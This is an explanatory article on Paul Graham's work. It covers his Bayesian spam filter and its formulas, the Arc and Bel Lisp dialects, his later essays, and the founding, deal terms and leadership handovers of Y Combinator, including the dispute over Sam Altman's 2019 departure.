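The most useful essay in the collection may be *A Plan for Spam* (2002), which describes a program that works out its own rules for recognizing junk email. Graham had spent about six months writing such rules himself. One that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

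The program starts with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. It counts how often each word occurs in each collection, including words in the headers and in the formatting code. To get a word's spam probability, it computes

```
s / (s + h)
```

where `s` is the word's count in spam divided by the number of spam messages, and `h` is twice its count in legitimate mail divided by the number of legitimate messages. (Each ratio has a maximum of 1.) Suppose a word occurs 100 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages. Then `s` is 0.025, `h` is 0.005 and the probability is about 0.83. Without the doubling it would be 0.91. Graham doubled the legitimate count on purpose, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing a spam. The program ignores words that are too rare, keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and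 gives a word it has never seen 0.4.

When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. For two words with probabilities *a* and *b*, Graham gives the formula

```
ab / (ab + (1 - a)(1 - b))
```

If the words score 0.9 and 0.8, the top is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the bottom is 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, so the result is about 0.97. The logic is easier to see with odds. A score of 0.9 means 9 to 1 in favor of spam and 0.8 means 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 36 to 1. Adding an innocent word that scores 0.2, or 4 to 1 against, cancels the 0.8 and brings the total back to 0.9. Graham's filter blocks only messages that score above 0.9, so this one would just get through.

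The multiplication is valid only if the words are independent, meaning that within spam, and within legitimate mail, the presence of one word doesn't change the chance of another appearing. Real words aren't independent. "Special" and "offers" tend to appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice and produces a result too close to 0 or 1. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) states the independence assumption in a note, along with the assumption that a message is equally likely to be spam or not before the filter reads it. Graham had boasted that his program produced an actual probability, while rival filters produced a meaningless score. Because the words are dependent and he deliberately doubled a count, his number is also a score, though it can still separate spam from other mail very effectively.

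Graham at first reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives (legitimate messages wrongly blocked). An improved version let through 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. By then he had counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, a figure he warned readers not to trust. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. All these results come from Graham's own mail, which was unusually easy to filter because the word "Lisp" practically guaranteed that a message was legitimate. But testing the filter on his own mail was fair, since he was recommending that everyone train a filter on theirs.

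After the essay appeared on Slashdot, readers told Graham that he was not the first to try this. Pantel and Lin had presented a Bayesian spam filter at a conference in 1998, and so had a group from Microsoft Research. Androutsopoulos and colleagues compared such filters with keyword filters, and the lecture notes *bayesian filtering* draw on their comparison. Pantel and Lin's filter caught 92% of spam but wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, which is too much for many people. Graham thought his filter did better mainly because it used the headers, and also because he had far more mail to train it on. This is an informed guess, since he hadn't rerun their experiment.

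His contribution was to make the method work well enough to use and to explain it to people who would write filters. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) dates a dramatic change in spam fighting to his article. In the *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham lists nine Bayesian filters for Microsoft Outlook. Others soon replaced parts of his mathematics. In Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, Gary Robinson describes how he changed the treatment of rare words and proposed another way to combine the probabilities, which Tim Peters of the SpamBayes project then developed further. Graham's boldest prediction was that most spammers would give up if filters stopped 95% of spam, because reaching the same number of people would cost them twenty times as much, but they have not given up.

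### Arc and Bel

Graham wrote his own filter in Arc, a dialect of Lisp that he hadn't released, so nobody could download it. Arc began as part of a project to build a web app for making other web apps. He had the idea in the spring of 2000 and moved to Cambridge to work on it with Dan Giffin, who had worked for Viaweb, and two undergraduates. Halfway through the summer, as Graham tells it, he realized that he didn't want to run a big company and no longer needed the money, so he gave up the company and kept only the language. He designed Arc mainly to make programs short. He announced it in 2001 and released it on January 29, 2008, after rewriting it with Morris.

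To show how short Arc programs could be, Graham challenged users of other languages to match a four-line example. It shows a page with a text box, then a page with only a link, and then, when the user clicks the link, the text they typed. A closure stores the text between pages, as in Viaweb. The challenge favored Arc because Graham had spent years on this problem. Some Lisp programmers admired how much Arc left out, while others thought it was just a few additions to Scheme. Graham wrote Hacker News and Y Combinator's internal software in Arc, and then became less keen to change the language because so much depended on it.

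Bel, his other dialect, was a more theoretical project. McCarthy had defined Lisp in 1960 by writing an interpreter for it, a program that carries out other programs, in Lisp itself, taking only a handful of basic operators as given. But McCarthy's Lisp lacked much of what a practical language needs, such as numbers and error handling, and later designers added these by other means. Graham wanted to see whether McCarthy's method could define a complete language. He worked on Bel from March 26, 2015 to October 12, 2019, mostly in England, and banned himself from writing essays for most of that time because after a three-month break he could barely understand his own code. Bel's interpreter was written in Bel, so to test it he had to get it running in Arc with what he calls "an egregious collection of hacks". Bel is a specification in the form of code, and his working version was only fast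 enough for testing. It shows how far McCarthy's idea can go, but programmers still need another Lisp for practical work.

### Later essays

The audience that surprised Graham in 2001 kept growing. In the biography on his website, he says the site gets around 25 million page views a year, or about 68,000 a day on average. That is more than twice the number that Slashdot sent him, though the figure counts page views rather than people, and there is no outside measurement to confirm it.

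Arguments over his essays became more bad-tempered as he moved further from programming. His essay on income inequality at the start of 2016 drew so many objections that he wrote a simplified version, and he blamed the criticism on "adventurous interpretations" of what he had said. Glyph (2016) disputed that explanation in *Taking Issue With Paul Graham's Premises*. Glyph was ambivalent about the politics but objected to the premises, and pointed to another critic, Eevee, who had found that the simplified version changed nothing of substance. Graham argues more generally in his memoir that essays have to tell people things they don't know, and that some people dislike this. No doubt some do, but that doesn't answer readers who think his claims are false.

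His best-known recent essay is *Founder Mode*, from September 2024. It came out of a talk that Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky gave at a Y Combinator event. Chesky had followed the standard advice to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs, and thought the results had been disastrous. Graham concluded that there are two ways to run a large company. Professional managers work through the people who report to them and treat each department as a black box, while founders can work directly with anyone in the company. His example was the annual retreat that Steve Jobs held for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

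The phrase "founder mode" spread through the technology industry within days. Critics thought it would give micromanagers an excuse, and Graham himself had predicted that founders who couldn't delegate would use it that way. He also admitted that nobody yet knew in detail what founder mode was, which makes the idea hard to test. The evidence for it has the same weakness as the evidence for Lisp, because founders who kept the same close control and ruined their companies are rarely asked to speak about it.

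In January 2025 Graham published *The Origins of Wokeness*, which traces the political correctness of the 1980s and its later revival to university humanities and social science departments. In *Good Writing*, published that May, he draws on his own method to argue that fixing a sentence that sounds bad tends to improve the idea, because the writer has to reconsider it. He limits this claim to people who work out their ideas by writing.

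## Y Combinator: funding startups in batches and the 2014 handover

By early 2005 Graham's essays had won him a following among young programmers. He had been meaning to invest in startups since the sale of Viaweb to Yahoo made him rich almost seven years earlier, but he hadn't yet invested in any.

Graham met Jessica Livingston at a party in October 2003, and they began dating. She ran marketing at a Boston investment bank and had interviewed for a job at a venture capital firm, which invests in startups in return for equity. Graham recalls in his memoir that during the weeks she waited for the firm's decision, he told her what he would change about venture capital. He thought firms should make many small investments instead of a few giant ones, back younger, more technical founders instead of business graduates, and let those founders stay on as chief executives. He later reasoned that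 the firms' habits dated from a time when startups were expensive and rare.

A founder who needed only $10,000 had no standard place to get it. According to Graham's *How Y Combinator Started* (2012), the money typically came from a friend's rich uncle, and often neither the investor, the founders nor the lawyer knew what the documents should look like.

Around this time Graham gave a talk on starting a startup to Harvard's undergraduate computer club. He told the students that successful founders were the best source of seed funding, because they could also give advice. Everyone seemed to look at him expectantly, and he blurted out "But not me!" because he was afraid of a flood of business plans. He felt guilty afterwards, as he admitted in the announcement that followed, *Summer Founders Program* (Graham, 2005).

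On March 11, 2005, Graham and Livingston were walking home from dinner in Harvard Square when they decided to start their own investment firm. Livingston agreed to quit her job to work for it, and over the next couple of days Graham recruited Morris and Blackwell, his old partners from Viaweb. Graham says he put in $100,000 and Morris and Blackwell put in $50,000 each. The firm was called Cambridge Seed for a few days, until the founders decided they didn't want a regional name. They renamed it after the Y combinator, which lets a function without a name call itself in the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions.

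Graham and Livingston ran the firm day to day, while Morris and Blackwell read applications and helped with interviews. In *Jessica Livingston* (Graham, 2015), Graham objects to an article that called the early company a "one-man show" and says that Livingston had the last word on everything, including whom to fund. During interviews, the three men asked technical questions while she mostly watched the applicants, and afterwards the men asked what she thought of them. Graham is writing warmly about his wife, but her part in the decisions would have mattered a great deal, because startups at that stage often had no product or numbers to judge. The partners thought Airbnb, the home-rental company, was a bad idea but funded it because they liked the founders.

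### The first summer

None of the four had experience as angel investors, people who put their own money into new companies. They thought the quickest way to learn was to fund many startups at once. Undergraduates took summer jobs anyway, so the program would offer them seed funding instead of a salary, and nobody would lose much if the companies failed. Graham announced the program on his website within days.

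Y Combinator had received 227 applications by the deadline, according to an essay Graham wrote in April 2005, or 225 according to his later accounts. The most common proposal was some mixture of a blog, a calendar, a dating site and the social network Friendster. Multiplayer games came second. Graham had expected to sort the applications into promising and unpromising, but he needed a third pile for promising people with unpromising ideas. He had some sympathy for them because he had once had an unpromising idea himself, selling websites to art galleries. Y Combinator's founders decided to print "Make something people want" on the program's T-shirts.

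They interviewed about 20 groups and funded eight, including the discussion site Reddit. Other founders in the batch included Sam Altman; Aaron Swartz, who had helped write a standard for web feeds; and Justin Kan and Emmett Shear, who later founded the video site Twitch. Every Tuesday they all had dinner in a building Graham owned in Cambridge. Graham cooked, and someone who knew about startups gave a talk. Between dinners the founders worked on their own projects in their own space.

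Ten weeks in, the startups presented to investors at the first Demo Day. Graham described it that October in *What I Did this Summer* (2005). Seven of the eight had a prototype, and Reddit had already launched. At a rehearsal the weekend before, every presentation had been terrible, so Graham warned the investors not to expect much polish. The founders then gave excellent presentations. He never found out how they had improved so quickly, but guessed that they had learned from watching each other.

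### What 6% was worth

Y Combinator invested $6,000 per founder, or $12,000 for a typical pair, in exchange for 6% of their company. The terms drew on Julian Weber's investment in Viaweb, $10,000 for 10%, and on the $6,000 that Morris said MIT graduate students got for the summer. A $12,000 investment valued a startup at $200,000, including the new cash, compared with $100,000 for Viaweb in Weber's deal. Graham concluded that his terms had to be fair because they were twice as good as those he had accepted. But he had been short of money when he accepted Weber's terms, so improving on them is weak evidence of fairness.

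He later offered a better argument. Graham (2007), in *The Equity Equation*, gave founders a test for any trade of equity, whether for money, an employee or anything else. Suppose they own all of a company and give up a fraction *n* of it. They keep 1 − *n*. If the trade multiplies the company's expected value by *m*, their remaining share is worth (1 − *n*) × *m* times what they had before. They gain if that is more than 1, which means

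```
m > 1 / (1 - n)
```

If Y Combinator takes 6% of a company, the founders gain if it raises the company's expected value by more than about 6.4%, since 1/0.94 is about 1.064. Graham's own example uses 7%, which requires an improvement of about 7.5%. If Y Combinator improves that company's prospects by 10%, the founders' stake is worth 0.93 × 1.1, or 1.023 times its original value, a gain of 2.3%. Graham asked whether anyone really believed his firm couldn't manage a 7.5% improvement in three months.

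By the same test, a startup should give the venture firm Sequoia the 30% it liked to take if the deal raises the startup's expected value by more than 43%. Graham thought Sequoia's name alone would do that for an average startup, although the firm funded only about 20 of the 6,000 plans it saw each year. The formula also limits how much equity an employee should get. A programmer who raises a company's expected value by 20% is worth at most 0.2/1.2 of it, or 16.7%, before subtracting salary and a margin for the company.

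The algebra is correct, but founders have to guess *m*, because nobody can run the same startup twice, once with the investor and once without. An average is also a better guide for an investor with shares in many companies than for founders who have only one. In the 2005 deal, though, adding $12,000 to a company worth $188,000 raised its value by 6.4%, so founders whose startup was worth less than $188,000 came out ahead on the money alone, and only those with a more valuable startup had to believe that the advice would also raise its value.

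### Why Y Combinator kept the batches

Graham and his partners had planned to invest as other firms did, judging each proposal as it came in. The summer program was supposed to be a one-time experiment, but by October they had decided to fund all their startups in batches, one in summer and one in winter.

Y Combinator funded startups in batches partly for convenience, since one dinner, speaker or Demo Day could serve every company. Starting a company is isolating, and the batch gave founders colleagues with the same problems. Several groups told Graham that the weekly dinners had saved them from having no social life at all. As the number of startups grew, alumni helped newcomers and startups became each other's first customers. Demo Day also put many investors in front of the same companies, and competition among investors tends to raise the price they pay.

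Graham insisted in 2005 that Y Combinator was the opposite of an incubator, a type of firm that usually made startups work in its offices. He thought such control drove away the independent people most likely to succeed. The biography on his website now calls Y Combinator "the first of a new type of startup incubator", so he seems to have accepted the term.

Graham predicted early on that three or four of the eight startups in the first batch would succeed, compared with about 10% of startups in general. He also found no correlation between the founders' ages and how well they were doing, which he took as support for his view that intelligence and energy matter much more than experience. Eight companies, assessed after one summer by the man who had invested in them, can't support much of a conclusion, and the founders were all between 18 and 28, so there were no experienced managers to compare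 them with. The batch was better evidence that people this young could build a working product and interest investors in it on less than $20,000. Graham wrote in March 2006 that he had no idea what the average returns might be and wouldn't know for years. He said the real motive was that it seemed "such a great hack" to produce companies that would otherwise not exist.

### California, money and Hacker News

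The second batch took place in Silicon Valley. At a conference that fall, Graham had noticed that there were many more startup people around San Francisco than around Boston, and he worried that someone there would copy Y Combinator. He wanted to be in Berkeley but had no time to find a building, so he persuaded Blackwell to give up part of his building in Mountain View. At the first dinner, the hosts had to warn everyone not to touch the walls because the paint was still wet.

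Y Combinator ran on its founders' own money until 2009, when it had grown too big for Graham to fund. It raised outside money for a couple of years, then went back to funding itself after the sale of Heroku, one of its startups. In 2011 the investor Yuri Milner and the firm SV Angel began offering another $150,000 to every startup in the program, as Ralston (2020) recounts in *A New Standard Deal*. Y Combinator later revised its terms several times. The table combines his history with Y Combinator's *The New Deal* and, for the current terms, Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*. The implied values are calculated by simple division.

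| Period | Paid for a fixed share | Share | Implied value | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (two founders) | $12,000 | 6% | $200,000 | none |
| Just before the 2014 change | about $17,000 | 7% | about $243,000 | $80,000 |
| 2014 | $120,000 | 7% | $1.71 million | none |
| 2018 | $150,000 | 7% | $2.14 million | none |
| From winter 2021 | $125,000 | 7% | $1.79 million | none |
| Now | $125,000 | 7% | $1.79 million | $375,000 |

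The $375,000 goes in through a "safe", a contract that turns into shares when the company next sells stock at a fixed price. Y Combinator gets the best terms that the startup gives any later safe investor. If another investor's safe caps the company's valuation at $15 million, Y Combinator's $375,000 becomes 2.5%, bringing its total stake to 9.5% before new shares dilute it. By Graham's test, founders who give up 9.5% need an improvement of about 10.5% to break even.

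At first, applicants came from the readers of Graham's essays. Hacker News, which opened in 2007 as Startup News, gave him another way to reach potential applicants. He had written it to test a new version of Arc. After a few months he was tired of reading only about startups and realized he wanted to attract people who hadn't founded one yet, so he changed the name and opened the site to anything intellectually interesting.

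Hacker News was good for Y Combinator but miserable for Graham. He estimates that when he had an urgent problem, there was a 60% chance that it concerned the forum. Running a forum while writing essays made things worse, because users posted misreadings of his essays and assumed he had seen them. Ignoring the misreadings made him seem to accept them, but answering encouraged more.

### Accents and women founders

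As Y Combinator became important, Graham's opinions about founders drew more scrutiny. In August 2013 he told Inc. magazine that a strong foreign accent was a bad sign in a chief executive. After many readers objected, he wrote on his website that he meant accents so strong that people had trouble understanding the founder, and that Y Combinator had seen this hurt companies. That claim is easier to defend, but in the interview he had also speculated that founders who kept such an accent might be clueless.

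A second dispute began that December, when the technology publication The Information ran an interview in which Graham appeared to say that Y Combinator couldn't make women see the world as hackers do, because they hadn't spent ten years programming. He replied that the published version had left out the word "these", and that he had been talking about women who weren't already programmers.

He returned to the criticism in his 2015 essay on Livingston. He wrote that the critics had treated Y Combinator as identical with him and ignored the woman who had the final say. Livingston was furious that people were accusing her company of sexism. She wrote three essays on female founders but published none, because the debate was so hostile. Graham also argued that critics were blaming Y Combinator for not funding more women than were starting companies.

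Livingston's authority meant that Graham didn't choose the startups alone, but it doesn't explain who applied. By Graham's own account, the early applicants were people who read his essays, and he built Hacker News to reach more people like them. If few women were in that audience, Y Combinator would have had few female applicants to choose from, however fairly it judged them.

### Handing over to Altman

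In 2010 Morris, who almost never gave unsolicited advice, told Graham to make sure Y Combinator wasn't "the last cool thing you do." Graham gradually understood this as advice to quit. The work had already taken up his time for Arc and was starting to cut into his time for essays. He decided that since Y Combinator wasn't his life's work, he would have to leave eventually.

In the summer of 2012 Graham's mother had a stroke caused by a blood clot from colon cancer. He flew to Oregon regularly to see her, and on one of the flights he realized he was ready to hand Y Combinator over. Livingston didn't want to be president, so they approached Altman, who said no because he wanted to start a company to build nuclear reactors. Graham kept asking, and Altman agreed in October 2013. His mother died on January 15, 2014.

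On February 21, 2014, Graham announced that Sam Altman would replace him as president of Y Combinator. He wrote in *Sam Altman for President* (Graham, 2014) that startups were becoming more common, that Y Combinator would have to grow with them, and that he wasn't the best person to grow it. Altman was already a partner there (Entis, *Paul Graham Steps Down as President of Y Combinator*, 2014). According to Graham's memoir, Altman took over with the winter 2014 batch, but according to the announcement, he would start with the next one. Altman was probably learning the job during the winter, since Graham stayed until March to get that batch through Demo Day.

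The change in ownership was more drastic than the change of president. The four founders had controlled Y Combinator through a company of their own, but they thought it couldn't last if it depended on them, so they let Altman reorganize it. Graham and Morris retired, and Livingston and Blackwell became ordinary partners. Graham started painting the day after he stopped work and continued until November, when he ran out of energy in the middle of a picture.

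In *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, Sataua (2026) reported Altman's remark that running Y Combinator taught him to govern, because a small shareholder can warn a startup about a mistake but can't give it orders. From 2015 Altman was also involved with OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that began as part of Y Combinator's research arm. On May 20, 2019, he announced that Geoff Ralston, a longtime partner, was taking over as president (Altman, 2019).

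### Did Graham fire him?

After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the Washington Post reported that Graham had fired him from Y Combinator in 2019. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* repeated the account. Graham denied it in 2024. He said that after OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work there full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it, and Altman agreed. Graham added that they would have been just as happy if Altman had given up OpenAI instead.

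A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reopened the question of how Altman left Y Combinator. Semafor covered it on April 6, 2026, in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*. According to the passages in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), several partners complained to Graham about Altman's behavior in 2018, and Graham and Livingston had a frank talk with him. Altman then agreed to leave but resisted in practice. The 2019 announcement described him as moving to chairman, but Y Combinator later removed that wording. The reporters also wrote that Graham told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

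Graham again denied removing him. He remembered a narrower conversation, after Altman had resigned, in which a partner told him that some partners had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had said they were all happy, so he was "either out of touch or lying to us." He added that Ralston had been wrong about the same thing.

The founders had given up control in 2014, which supports Graham's statement that they had no legal power to fire anyone and could apply only "moral pressure", so "fired" is the wrong word. But moral pressure from the founders may have been hard to refuse, and Graham himself confirms that the partners were discontented. It is still disputed whether he knew about their discontent before Altman left and acted on it. Farrow and Marantz relied on several Y Combinator founders and partners, unnamed in this account, and on documents from the time. Graham speaks under his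 own name about his own actions, but he also chose Altman for the job. His explanation about OpenAI could be true and still leave out part of the reason Altman left.

### Y Combinator today

Y Combinator has funded more than 5,000 startups, according to its *Press & Media* page, and more than 100 of them, or about 2%, are worth over $1 billion each. The page gives their combined value as over $800 billion in one place and over $600 billion in another, probably because someone updated only one of the figures. Both figures are for the whole value of the companies, and Y Combinator owns only a small part of each. A few companies account for much of the total. According to Y Combinator's *YC turns builders into formidable founders*, Stripe, which handles online payments, is worth $107 billion, and Airbnb was worth over $100 billion when it went public in 2020. Reddit, from the first batch, went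 public in 2024 at $6.4 billion.

Y Combinator's program still resembles the one it ran in 2005. It lasts three months, with Demo Day after 11 weeks, and includes a weekly talk by someone from the startup world, which is now strictly off the record. But there are now four batches a year, each big enough that the partners divide it into three groups and then into sections of 6 to 10 companies, according to Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC*.

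Y Combinator's *People* page lists all four founders as retired. Graham, who had moved to England in 2016, said in 2021 that he still spent a few hours a week talking to alumni and to new startups whose work interested him. Y Combinator advertises him as someone startup founders might meet, and its own founders are sometimes guests at the weekly meetups. Graham and Livingston also seem to monitor the management informally. Graham wrote in 2026 that every president tends to tell them the partners are happy, and that they have learned to ask the partners directly.
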